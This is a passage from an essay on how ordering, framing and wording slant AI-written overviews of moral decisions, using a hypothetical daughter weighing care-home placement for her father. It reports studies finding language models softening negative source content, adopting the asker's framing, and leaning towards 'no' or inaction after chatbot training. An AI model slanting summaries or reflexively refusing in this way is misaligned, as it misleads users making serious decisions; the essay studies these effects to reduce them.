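It is hard to predict whether the early or late sentences in an overview of eight or nine sentences will influence Ruth more. The overview is short, and she doesn't have to report a view until she has finished, which points to primacy. But each sentence may set her thinking about her father, and if she stops to weigh every one, she is updating step by step, which points to recency. Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2006) cite a different theory, by the psychologists Hastie and Park, that judgments people form while reading tend to show primacy and judgments they form later from memory tend to show recency. On that account, the early sentences might influence Ruth more while she reads on the sofa, and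 the later ones might influence her more the next morning.

An early point can also change how a later one sounds. *Sequential information processing in persuasion* describes how one point in a message may boost or discredit the next. If the overview has told Ruth that her father can no longer speak up for himself, "trained carers could help him" may sound like a way to bypass his wishes. Giving each point a fixed numerical strength can't capture this, because a later point's strength depends on what came before it.

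The options within a sentence also have an order. People tend to prefer options they meet early or late to those in the middle, according to *Serial-position effects in preference construction* (Canic and Pachur, 2014). So if the trial month comes second of three, its place in the list may make it less appealing, but being between two extremes may make it more appealing, as with the middle product in a range. Nobody can say which effect would be stronger for Ruth.

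### Order effects in moral judgment

Moral psychologists have studied the effects of order mostly through trolley problems. In 1996 Lewis Petrinovich and Patricia O'Neill found that people's answers to such dilemmas depended partly on which other dilemmas they had read first. This raised the question of whether order would affect professional philosophers less.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, found order effects of similar size in professional philosophers and two groups of non-philosophers. For a tougher test, reported in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 academics from other fields. Everyone read two cases in random order. In Switch, someone diverts a runaway boxcar away from five people onto a track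 where it kills one. The other case was either Push, in which someone shoves a hiker into the boxcar's path to save the five, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person into its path. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 meaning neither good nor bad.

| Case | Average when read first | Average when read second | Effect size d |
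|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |

People rated the second case more like the first. Ratings of Switch changed most, from the good side of the midpoint when it came first to just on the bad side when it came second. Order also affected whether people saw a moral difference between the cases. When Switch came first, 24% gave it the same rating as Push, compared with 45% when it came second.

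Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and how they would respond to other versions of the case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants spent a median of 98 seconds on the first case, against 49 for the others. They also distinguished more between the two cases, giving them the same rating 39% of the time against 54%. But the order effects were no smaller. A minute and a half is not much time for reflection, and Ruth will think about her father for days.

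Expertise didn't help either. The study found no statistically significant difference between philosophers and other academics, though it was large enough to detect a small one. Philosophers who said they were experts on these very problems, or that they already had a stable opinion, shifted as much as the rest. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the pair alike when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. That was a larger shift than among the other philosophers, but the comparison fell just short of significance and rests on 99 people.

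The evidence is weaker that the order of cases affects which general principles people endorse. The doctrine of double effect, which holds that using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect, would justify treating Push and Switch differently. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers who read the Switch-type case first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who read the Push-type case first. They seemed to be choosing a principle to fit the ratings they had just given. The 2015 study did not replicate this. Philosophers' endorsement was 59% with Switch first and 62% with it second, and the other academics shifted slightly in the opposite direction from the prediction. Only 66 philosophers in the later study were in conditions close to the original, too few to settle the matter. The choice of cases did have some effect. Of the philosophers who read Drop,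 32% said that harming someone face to face was morally better than harming at a distance, compared with 22% of those who read Push.

Critics published two replies in the journal *Synthese*. Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood pointed out that most of these studies ask for a rating after each case, so a changed rating may show that people learned something from the first case. They call an order effect "genuine" only if it appears in a judgment made after people have seen everything. They added that order affects perception too, yet nobody stops relying on perception. They also argued that order sometimes carries information, since a smile followed by a frown differs from a frown followed by a smile.

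Schwitzgebel answered that experts were unlikely to learn anything relevant from two familiar puzzles. He also argued that the effect on endorsement of the doctrine, which came at the end, was a genuine order effect even by the critics' definition. The second answer relies on the 2012 result that the larger study failed to reproduce. The first is stronger for philosophers than for Ruth, who could easily learn something from an earlier example.

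Regina Rini raised a different puzzle about the 2012 study. A philosopher who has taught trolley problems for years should remember her answer, and memory shouldn't depend on the order of the questions. Rini suggested that some participants may never have settled on an answer, which is harmless as long as they know it and don't build theories on their intuitions. Schwitzgebel replied with the 2015 data, in which people who reported stable views were no less affected by order. Rini was not fully persuaded, because few professionals like to describe their opinions as unstable.

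The main limitation for a writer of overviews is that these studies reorder whole cases, each with its own characters and rating, whereas an overview orders considerations within a single answer. The results apply most directly when an overview uses a comparison. If Ruth reads about a man who broke a promise to a dying friend before she reads about her own promise, she may judge her promise by comparison with his. The belief-adjustment experiments do reorder single items, but the items are clues about aircraft or company accounts. Neither body of research measures how much order matters in a moral overview.

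### Reading the AI before or after other people

The order in which people read an overview and other sources also matters, because they seldom consult an overview alone. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this with Amazon's AI summaries of customer reviews. They asked 278 Americans to imagine buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants first saw the seller's description. Half then read an AI summary followed by four customer reviews, and the other half read the reviews first. All participants rated the product on two five-point scales after each stage.

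The researchers made a positive and a negative version of each summary by reversing its judgments while keeping the same features and sentence structure. They also chose favourable or unfavourable reviews, so the reviews sometimes agreed with the summary and sometimes contradicted it.

Summaries influenced people more when they came before the reviews. At the average prior rating, the statistical model implies that a summary moved attitudes in its own direction by about 0.9 points when it came first and about 0.4 points when it came second. Reviews moved people about equally in either position, so Wang and colleagues' description of the effect as anchoring on whichever source comes first fits only the summaries.

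This result fits poorly with the belief-adjustment model, which predicts that when people give a rating after every stage, as participants did here, the later of two conflicting sources will have more influence. The reviews kept their full weight when they came second, but the summaries did not, perhaps because a summary of customer opinion adds little once someone has read the reviews. Negative summaries had by far the largest effect when they came first, but most people had probably just formed a good impression from the seller's description, so their ratings had more room to fall than to rise.

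Participants didn't seem to notice how much the summaries had influenced them. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in about 16% of cases, but it affected their ratings more than the reviews did in 27% to 28%. Helpfulness and influence are different, so some of the mismatch may be reasonable. Still, asking Ruth whether the order affected her would probably not reveal much.

The summaries in the experiment were more one-sided than real ones, and buying garbage bags for an imaginary friend is very different from deciding whether to move a parent. If the pattern holds for Ruth, though, an overview will influence her more if she reads it before talking to her brother and the dementia nurse than if she reads it afterwards, although those conversations could still correct it. Wang and colleagues suggest that platforms might place the AI summary after some of the human sources.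 Placement mattered less in Xu and colleagues' study of search pages, but people can skim a page in any order, so an item's position only partly determines when they read it. A chatbot can't make Ruth ring her brother first, but it can ask whether she has spoken to him.

### The last sentence

Readers expect a conclusion at the end of a text, because essays, court judgments and doctors' letters put one there. So the last sentence can work as a verdict even if it doesn't mention either option. Suppose an otherwise fair overview for Ruth ended in one of these ways:

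- "In the end, his safety has to come first." After two night walks, few readers would take this as anything but advice to move him.
- "Your promise matters, but so does your health." The word "but" gives the point to whatever follows it. With the halves swapped, the sentence leans the other way.
- "What would he have wanted before he became ill?" He answered that four years ago, so the question amounts to advice to keep him at home.
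- "Would you like help writing to the care home?" The offer is useful, and it assumes that she has decided.

Both of Ruth's original overviews close with "Only you and your family can decide", but the token concession just before that line still largely works as the ending. If readers hold a feeble argument against the side it supports, the end is the worst place for one, though a writer who believes that readers are influenced most by what they read last might think this placement generous to the weaker side.

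Nobody seems to have tested the closing sentences of moral overviews on readers, so the size of the effect is anyone's guess. Fixing them costs almost nothing, however. A good ending tells Ruth what she could find out that would change the picture:

> You could check this week whether the home would take him for a trial month, and whether a night sitter is available and affordable.

This leaves both options open and gives her something to do. If the chatbot offers more help, it should offer to draft questions for the home and for the sitter.

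### Four remedies and what they cost

The evidence doesn't establish whether the beginning or the end of an overview influences readers more, so a writer can't correct for order by moving the neglected side to the more influential position. Four remedies are common, and each makes the overview somewhat harder to read.

| Remedy | What it achieves | What it leaves | Cost to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
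| Random order | No option gains across many readers | Each reader still gets one order | Related points end up apart |
| A stated ordering rule | The reader knows why something comes first | The effect itself | One extra clause |
| A side-by-side table | Both options are in view together | Left column and top row still come first | Short cells lose the qualifications |
| An order the reader chooses | The writer no longer decides | The menu has an order, and people may pick what they already favour | An extra step before any help |

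Random order suits a chatbot that answers the same question thousands of times, because the tilts in individual answers cancel out. It does less for Ruth, who reads one version. If she asks again, or her brother asks, the emphasis may be different, and the two of them may argue about it. Random order also breaks up the argument. The reply to the promise makes no sense four sentences before the promise, and words such as "but" and "also" no longer connect the right sentences. Separate code has to do the randomising, because a language model asked for a random order may still tend to put the same consideration first.

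The easiest approach is to state a rule for the order, but the choice of rule matters. "Most urgent first" puts the night walks at the top. "In the order you mentioned them" may reflect Ruth's own leaning back to her, even though it sounds neutral, because she may have started with whatever already weighed most with her. Alphabetical order is visibly arbitrary, and reads like an index. Stating the rule probably won't remove the effect of the order. Order still influenced the philosophers in the 2015 study, although most of them knew about trolley problems and a third had heard about earlier research on philosophers' answers to them.

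A table should weaken order effects because the reader can look back and forth. There is some indirect support for this in Sarnoff's finding that people who updated on signals one at a time ended up with more extreme beliefs than people who got the same information in a single summary. On a phone, though, the columns may stack, which restores the sequence. An empty cell also looks like a missing argument, so writers feel pressure to fill it. Tables work well for facts with a common scale, such as cost, notice periods and night staffing, but badly for promises, because a cell has room for "Your promise" but not for the circumstances in which she made it.

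Letting Ruth choose where to start ("Shall I start with his safety, your promise or your own health?") respects her most, but it also takes the most effort from her, and exhausted people tend to want an answer. She may also read only the first part.

For a paragraph of prose, a combination works better than any one of these remedies. Put each reason beside the one that answers it, give the first word to one option and the last to the other, and alternate which side leads within the pairs. For Ruth's eight considerations and the reply to the promise, that gives:

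| Place | Consideration | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | He has gone out alone at night twice | Move |
| 2 | Alarms, night sitters and respite stays could make home safer | Home |
| 3 | She promised | Home |
| 4 | Neither of them knew then how the illness would go | Move |
| 5 | What he seems to want and enjoy now | Either |
| 6 | A move can leave him confused and distressed | Home |
| 7 | Trained carers can meet needs that will grow | Move |
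| 8 | She is exhausted | Move |
| 9 | A permanent move is hard to undo | Home |

The belief-adjustment model gives a rough estimate of the benefit. Suppose every consideration has a strength of 0.6, the fifth counts for neither side, and Ruth updates after each one, starting from 0.5. If the overview gave all the reasons for the move and then all the reasons for home, she would end at 0.03, and in the opposite order at 0.97. With the order in the table she would end at 0.35, and with that order reversed at 0.65. The effect of reversing the list therefore shrinks from about 0.95 to 0.29. Real considerations aren't equally strong and real readers don't update by multiplying, so only the direction of the change can be trusted.

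A chatbot can remove much of the remaining tilt, on average across users, by showing half of them the list in reverse order. The sentence about the promise also has to be rewritten so that the reply comes first: "You made the promise before either of you knew how the illness would go, and many people would still feel bound by it." The reversed list opens with the fact that a move is hard to undo and ends with the night walks. Some writers will refuse to put a danger last, which is reasonable when a parent is walking out into the cold. They can keep the night walks at the top for everyone, tell Ruth that the most urgent matter comes first, and accept that the order may favour the move a little.

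## Choosing the words

After selecting and ordering Ruth's considerations, the writer still has to word each one. There are usually several true ways to do this, and some make the move sound better than others. Psychologists have studied one narrow case of this, valence framing, for more than 40 years.

### Lives saved and lives lost

The classic example, with 200 people saved or 400 dead, comes from a 1981 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group read about lives saved and another about deaths:

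| Wording | Certain programme | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | A one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | A one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 die |

The two rows describe the same programmes, but 72% of the people who read about lives saved chose the certain programme, compared with 22% of those who read about deaths. McDonald, Graves and colleagues recount this result in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (2021).

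Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that each further life saved or lost matters slightly less to people than the one before. In later work on money, they estimated that a gain or loss of x feels about as large as x to the power 0.88. (Losses also count for about double, which doesn't affect this comparison.) Using the same exponent for lives gives:

$$\text{lives saved: } 200^{0.88} \approx 106 \;>\; \tfrac{1}{3}\times 600^{0.88} \approx 93$$

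$$\text{deaths: } 400^{0.88} \approx 195 \;>\; \tfrac{2}{3}\times 600^{0.88} \approx 186$$

The certain programme therefore feels better than the gamble when the text counts lives saved, and worse when it counts deaths.

McDonald and colleagues pooled 146 experiments on valence framing in moral judgment, with 49,564 participants. They excluded choices about a participant's own treatment but included medical decisions made for someone else, which is roughly Ruth's position. Where separate groups read the two wordings, the average effect was d = 0.50. That is probably too high, because small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the literature, and suspiciously many results fell right at the usual threshold for significance. After the researchers added estimates for 93 missing results, the effect fell to d = 0.22. The first figure is about as large as the gap between readers of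 the two opposed AI search summaries, and the second is less than half of that. The correction is crude because it assumes that the full set of results would be symmetrical, even though these experiments differed a lot, but 0.22 is still the safer number to plan with.

They also checked whether the effect depended on the type of study. These figures are from before the correction:

| Comparison | Effect sizes (d) | Statistically significant difference? |
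|---|---|---|
| Original disease problem / all other scenarios | 0.55 / 0.46 | Yes |
| Lives at risk / no lives at risk | 0.51 / 0.43 | No |
| Students / other people | 0.52 / 0.46 | No |
| Online / in person | 0.50 / 0.50 | No |

So the effect isn't confined to students or to questions of life and death. It may still apply less to Ruth than the table suggests, because about 85% of the results came from the disease problem or a close variant, in which one option is usually certain and the other is a gamble. Both of Ruth's options are uncertain, and Tversky and Kahneman's explanation makes no clear prediction for her. A simpler kind of framing is more relevant, in which a good-sounding figure makes the thing it describes look better. For example, "Seven in ten residents settle" would make the care home look better.

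Expertise doesn't seem to protect people from framing effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 study gave philosophers and other academics versions of the disease problem. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when they read about deaths and 32% when they read about lives saved. Among other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. Philosophers who already knew about framing effects were no less affected, and a required pause for reflection didn't reduce the effect either.

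### How many people change their minds

Some philosophers think certain moral judgments need no supporting argument because the intuitions behind them are reliable. Framing effects challenge this view. In 2014, Demaree-Cotton defended the reliability of intuitions in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, concluding from a smaller set of studies that about 80% of moral intuitions don't change with the frame.

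McDonald and colleagues object that she missed many published studies and misread the ones she had. She subtracted the share of people who made a judgment under one wording from the share who made it under the other, and treated the difference as the share of people whose judgment the wording had changed. But most of these experiments show each person only one wording. Suppose 60% of one group approve of an act, and 40% of another group approve when the wording changes. At least 20% of people must be sensitive to the wording, but the true share could be much higher if some people respond to it in the opposite direction, because their changes cancel out. If p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, then:

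$$|p_1 - p_2| \;\le\; \text{share who change} \;\le\; \min(p_1+p_2,\; 2-p_1-p_2)$$

The disease problem's figures of 72% and 22% are consistent with anywhere from 50% to 94% of people changing their answer when the wording changes. Demaree-Cotton's method always gives the lowest possible value, here 50%. The highest values are not very plausible, since they would require many people to react to the wording in the opposite way to the overall trend. Her estimate could therefore be roughly right for many scenarios, but the group comparisons can't establish that.

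The obvious solution is to show the same people both wordings. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) did this for four types of framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects* and concluded that the case against the reliability of some moral judgments is stronger than before. But participants who notice that both wordings describe the same case can deliberately answer consistently. Sinnott-Armstrong, who also co-wrote the meta-analysis, had argued since at least 2008 that framing effects make moral intuitions unreliable.

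Two other replies matter more to someone writing for Ruth. *Reliable but not home free?* (2016) argues that even if framing seldom changes which intuition people have, it still affects how strong that intuition is. A reader who leaned slightly towards the care home might become sure of it and stop looking for a night sitter. More reassuringly, Dabbagh, in *Intuitions about moral relevance*, discusses a study in which framing did not affect which features of a case people found morally relevant. If that holds for Ruth, wording could change how much weight she gives the promise, but she would still see that it matters.

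### Do the two wordings say the same thing?

The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argued in 2006 that two logically equivalent descriptions can still give a listener different information, because speakers have reasons for choosing one over the other. McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson had earlier found that people tend to call a glass "half empty" if it used to be full and "half full" if it used to be empty, so a listener who hears "half empty" can reasonably guess that the glass used to be full. Similarly, a nurse who tells Ruth that three in ten residents haven't settled after three months may have picked that wording because she thinks three in ten is a lot, and it would be reasonable for Ruth to take the wording as a sign of that.

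David Mandel made a more specific objection to the disease problem in 2014. People may read "200 people will be saved" as meaning at least 200, and "400 people will die" as at least 400, which would make the certain programme better in the first version than in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains their results. Experts should know that the numbers are meant to be exact, yet they showed the same effect. And when people had just read a similar scenario in the opposite wording, their choices moved closer to 50%, which shouldn't happen if they were only following the meaning of the sentence in front of them. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman accept that some other rational explanation might work.

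McDonald and colleagues reply that the information objection has to be argued case by case, and that it doesn't alter the size of the effects they measured. That seems right. The objection may show that some readers are reasonable, but it doesn't make the wording harmless. A nurse's choice of words may reflect years of watching people move in, while a chatbot's may reflect only habits picked up in training, in which case Ruth sensibly takes a hint that has no judgment behind it. If the writer thinks that three in ten is high, it is better to say so and give the comparison, as in "three in ten, which is more than at most homes nearby".

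### One paragraph, written twice

Outside the laboratory, writers seldom choose between wordings that mean exactly the same thing. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes a test scenario in which Carl can save five swimmers by luring a shark towards himself, with a fisherman in its path. The question about the case mentions either the people saved or the people killed. Both wordings are accurate, but each mentions only one result of what Carl would be doing. Most slanted wording in an overview is similarly accurate but incomplete.

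Here is a paragraph for Ruth that leans towards the move (the Move version):

> Your father wandered off alone on two nights this winter. A promise was made four years ago that he would never live in a care home, and some people would say it still counts. Settling into a home might perhaps unsettle him at first. Trained carers will meet his needs as they grow. You are exhausted.

And here it is again, leaning towards keeping him at home (the Home version):

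> On two nights this winter your father went out for a walk. Four years ago you promised him that you would never put him away, and a promise to a parent counts. Uprooting him will leave him confused and distressed. According to care homes, trained carers may be able to meet some of his needs as they grow. You seem to be tired.

Both versions have five sentences, with the same considerations in the same order. The writer has changed four things:

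| | Move version | Home version |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded words | "wandered off", "settling into a home" | "put him away", "uprooting him" |
| Hedging | Distress "might perhaps" follow; carers "will" meet his needs | Distress "will" follow; carers "may" meet "some" needs |
| Voice | "A promise was made" | "you promised him" |
| Attribution | "some people would say that it still counts" | "a promise to a parent counts" |

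Philosophers call words that both describe and judge an act "thick terms". "Abandon" is a clear example, since nobody can abandon a parent innocently. "Put away" is nearly as loaded, because people also use it for storing dishes and jailing criminals. "Place", the usual professional word, sounds neutral, but "placing a parent" describes the move as an administrative task in which the parent has no part.

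It is hard to say how much such words matter. In the partisan news experiment, milder words made no detectable difference to conservative readers. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) includes a survey on ambiguous dilemmas in which about 57% of choices favoured breaking a rule. Adding an emotional detail, or one about consequences or relationships, raised that share, and the relationship detail raised it most. These versions changed the context as well as the wording, so the survey can't isolate the effect of wording. The results still suggest care with phrases such as "your own father", which remind Ruth of a bond without telling her anything new.

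**Hedging.** Each hedge in the Move version looks like ordinary caution, but the slant comes from where the hedges are placed. The writer doubts the father's distress twice and never doubts the carers. The Home version does the reverse. Counting hedges across a whole text would miss this, because the two versions would score about the same. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* uses such a count, subtracting the number of words like "perhaps" and "seems" from the number of words like "clearly" and "definitely". The differences it found were also small. When a story was in the third person, models' explanations scored as more confident by 0.082 words per 100, which is less than one word in a thousand.

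**Voice.** "A promise was made" leaves out both Ruth and her father, so the promise sounds like an old agreement between strangers. Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky (2010) tested a closely related choice by comparing descriptions of an accident that named the person who caused it with descriptions that left that person out. Readers blamed the person more and wanted them to pay more for the damage when the description named them, even if the readers had also watched a video of the event. Blame for an accident differs from how binding a promise feels, but both depend on the reader seeing who did what.

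**Attribution.** Since people disagree about whether Ruth's promise still binds her, "some people would say" is a fair way to report a moral view. It becomes unfair when the writer attributes one side's views and states the other's plainly. Overview B attributes its main claim about the promise to "many people" but states plainly that a move is hard to undo, which is fine because that is a fact. In the Home version, "according to care homes" makes an ordinary fact about trained carers sound like advertising.

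### How slant gets into a model's wording

A chatbot can write a slanted paragraph without anyone having chosen its words. One source of slant is the text it summarises. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models summarise 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 news interviews. Another model then labelled each source and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. The label changed in 21.86% of cases overall:

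| Model | Reviews that changed tone | Interviews that changed tone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 22.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 21.9% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% |

Complete reversals between positive and negative were rare, at about 2% or less for each model. Positive reviews mostly became neutral. Among the interviews, the most common change was from negative to neutral, followed by neutral to negative.

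Some of these changes may reflect good summarising. In one example, a customer praises a tablet's apps, complains about its storage and ends by returning it. The labelling model classed the review as neutral and its summary as negative, but the customer's conclusion was negative. The models are also old and mostly small, and Alessa and colleagues didn't test whether the changes affected readers. Still, a drift from negative to neutral would matter to Ruth. If a carer had written on a forum that her mother screamed for a week after the move, "some residents need time to adjust" would be a poor summary.

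A model can also adopt the viewpoint of the person asking. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* tested this with 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Small edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of the verdicts from four models, about as many as changed when the models were given the same text again. Retelling the story from a different point of view, with the forum's jargon removed, altered 24.3%.

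In the condition closest to a moral overview, the models got only the story and no instructions to judge it. They mostly offered support and practical advice, and blamed the narrator in 9.2% of replies, compared with 38.2% when they had to give a verdict first. Another model inferred who was to blame from each free-form reply, and even two human readers agreed on the exact category only 66% of the time. But the readers agreed 89% of the time on whether the narrator was to blame, so the drop is probably real.

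But models don't always side with a confident narrator. In one story, a man had tried to talk his anxious girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. The way a story is told affects the models' judgments, and the direction of the effect can be hard to predict.

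*Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares value-laden retellings with ordinary paraphrases. One retelling changed "a post with harmful ideology" to "a contested idea raising an open debate". Such retellings changed 36% to 47% of the decisions of three small models, compared with 18% to 22% for ordinary paraphrases. The researchers report similar patterns in larger models. Their raters scored the retellings highly for keeping the facts, though some people would say "contested" drops the claim of harm. If Ruth writes "I can't cope with Dad wandering" and her brother writes "My sister wants to put Dad away", each is likely to get an overview written partly in their own terms.

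The third source of slant is the model's own biases. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans and two further groups of 474 and 491 people. In moral dilemmas, the models favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no" however the question was phrased, which people did not. In an everyday example from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, models tend to say no both when asked whether to leave an important call to help a roommate and when asked whether to stay on the call instead of helping.

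For Ruth, the two leanings would agree if she asked "Should I move him?", since both "no" and doing nothing mean keeping him at home. If she asked "Should I keep him at home?", they would conflict. Both biases probably come from the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed both biases, while the version without that training did not. Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, told Dolan that nobody had yet tested how much the biases influence users.

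Later work suggests that the leaning towards "no" belongs largely to the answer format. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found it in older models, whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Haonan Huang, 2026) then tested ten frontier models in 1.35 million trials. A "yes" can reflect support for the proposal, a bias towards the word, or a bias towards its position on the page, so the study varied these separately. On a scale from −1 to +1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a bias of −0.91, of which −0.70 came from the word and −0.21 from the position. GPT-5.6-Luna had almost no bias by this measure (−0.08), but a bias of +0.42 towards approving whatever the question proposed appeared only when neutral labels such as A and B replaced "yes" and "no".

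When the models instead stated their decisions in their own words, the results were much steadier. Two families of models that classified these answers agreed 99.3% of the time, and the answers correlated closely with the same models' ratings on a numerical scale (median 0.87). This is encouraging for overviews, which are also free text. But Huang showed the models both courses of action, whereas Ruth's question names only one, and he measured whether models weighed consequences or followed rules, so his results don't show whether free-text answers lean towards inaction. A model with a stable opinion could also express it through its choice of verbs every time.

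### Finding fairer words

The simplest remedy for valence framing is to give both halves of any figure, as in "Seven in ten residents settle within three months, and three in ten do not" (the same invented figure as before). Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results indirectly support this, since people who had already met the opposite wording gave less lopsided answers, though some may just have been trying to be consistent. One half still has to come first, so a writer with several figures can alternate between starting with the good half and starting with the bad.

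A writer can check for loaded words by asking someone who would move Ruth's father and someone who would keep him at home to cross out anything they would refuse to say themselves. "Move him into a care home" should remain, while "put him away" and "uproot" should not. This can go too far if it leaves only a euphemism. Suppose the home has a dementia wing that staff keep locked. One side may prefer "secure unit" and the other "locked ward", and a compromise like "specialist setting" would hide the fact that matters most to him. It is better to drop the label and write that staff keep the outer doors locked and take residents into the garden. Ruth can then judge whether her father would find that unbearable.

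Hedging evenly means matching the strength of each hedge to the strength of the evidence, not giving each side an equal number of maybes. If night sitters reliably prevent night walks and the evidence on care homes is thin, the overview should sound more certain about night sitters than about care homes. One hedge per claim is enough, and a number is better. Moral claims need the same treatment on both sides, so if "some people think" introduces the view that the promise still holds, it should also introduce the view that the promise has lapsed.

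With these changes, the paragraph might read:

> Your father has gone out alone at night twice this winter. Four years ago you promised him you would never move him into a care home, and people disagree about how far a promise like that still binds you. A move can leave someone with dementia confused and distressed. Seven in ten residents settle within three months, and three in ten do not. Trained carers can help him as his needs grow. You are sleeping badly.

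The last sentence uses what Ruth wrote about herself. "Exhausted" would be the writer's diagnosis, and "tired" would play it down.

It is hard to get a chatbot to write this way every time. Alessa and colleagues told one model to be an unbiased summariser and not to alter the tone. Its tone changes went from 21.9% to 21.0% for the interviews and from 14.5% to 15.2% for the reviews. Making the model less likely to choose negative words cut the figure for reviews to 13.6%, but the summaries then relied much more on the opening of each review. Hwang and colleagues found that instructing small models to be objective raised the rate of changed decisions from between 22% and 32% to just over 50%. Random answers would produce about the same rate when there are two options, so the instruction may have confused the models more than it biased them. Either way, the output still needs checking after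 a model has been told to be neutral. Hwang and colleagues' own method did reduce the changes, to between 13% and 21%, but it adjusts the model's internal workings, so only someone with access to those can use it.

A more promising approach for ordinary users of a model is DeFrame, which Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) introduced in *DeFrame*. It makes the model look at the question from the other side before it settles on an answer. Applied to Ruth, it would work like this:

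1. The model drafts an overview in answer to "Should I move my father into a care home?"
2. It restates the question the other way round, as "Should I keep my father at home?"
3. It compares the two questions and writes itself a short guideline, such as "describe the promise in the same words whichever option the user mentions".
4. It revises the draft to follow the guideline.

Lim and colleagues tested this on social stereotypes, where a model might reject "men are more rational than women" but accept "women are more emotional than men". Across eight models, the method cut the gap between the two framings by 92% on a multiple-choice benchmark. The effect was weaker when models wrote free text, which is closer to an overview: for Llama-3.1-8B, the gap in harmful answers fell from 3.1 percentage points to 1.7. Asking the same model only to revise its answer, without the other steps, widened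 the multiple-choice gap on questions about gender, so seeing the question reversed seems to matter.

Nobody appears to have tried DeFrame on moral overviews, and the main experiments used small models. It also makes four calls to the model for each question, which adds up over millions of users. A company could test whether the extra calls are worthwhile by generating overviews for both versions of Ruth's question, with and without DeFrame, and checking whether the descriptions of the promise, the home and her father still change with the question.

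Even when a method works, someone has to decide what it should aim for. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* points out that correcting a cognitive bias requires choosing how to fix it, and that many biases are useful. The leaning towards inaction is an example. Some of it is probably an accident of training that developers should remove. But a permanent move is hard to undo, so a chatbot with no preference for waiting would give Ruth worse advice.

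## Checking the text for slant

A chatbot writes a new overview for everyone who asks, so someone has to check what it usually produces. An auditor can do much of this without testing readers, by collecting a batch of answers, comparing them with a list of what they could have mentioned, and counting what they include and omit.

### Forty answers to one question

An audit of Ruth's question might go like this:

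1. Send her message to the chatbot 40 times, each time in a new conversation, with memory off and the settings that the public gets. Record the model version and the date.
2. Split each answer into considerations, so that "he would be safer and you could sleep" counts as two.
3. Match the considerations to the reference set, which for Ruth is the list of twelve. Count each one once, however often the answer repeats it.
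4. Work out how much of the reference set each answer mentions, and how much of each answer is in the reference set.
5. Count the reasons, words and hedges for each option separately, and note which option the opening reason favours.

Step 4 produces two scores, which Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, define as coverage and validity. If M is the set of considerations in the answer and H is the reference set, then:

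$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|H|} \qquad\qquad \text{validity} = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|M|}$$

All the audit figures for Ruth are invented. Suppose one of the 40 answers mentions eight considerations. Six are in the reference set: the night walks, her exhaustion, the promise, the trained carers, visiting as his daughter, and the cost. The other two are that her father would have company of his own age and that the home is probably nearer a hospital. Coverage is 6/12 = 0.50 and validity is 6/8 = 0.75.

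The two unmatched reasons should be treated differently. The chatbot has no information about where the home is, so the hospital claim is a guess and should lower validity. Company is a decent reason that the nurse and the families happened not to mention, and adding it to the list would raise coverage to 7/13 = 0.54 and validity to 7/8 = 0.88. An auditor should read whatever fails to match before blaming the chatbot. Someone other than the auditor should approve additions, or the list will gradually shift toward the chatbot's answers and become less able to detect their faults.

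Either score is easy to maximize on its own. An answer with all 12 considerations and 18 far-fetched ones has a coverage of 1 but a validity of 0.4, while an answer that mentions only the promise has a validity of 1 but a coverage of 0.08.

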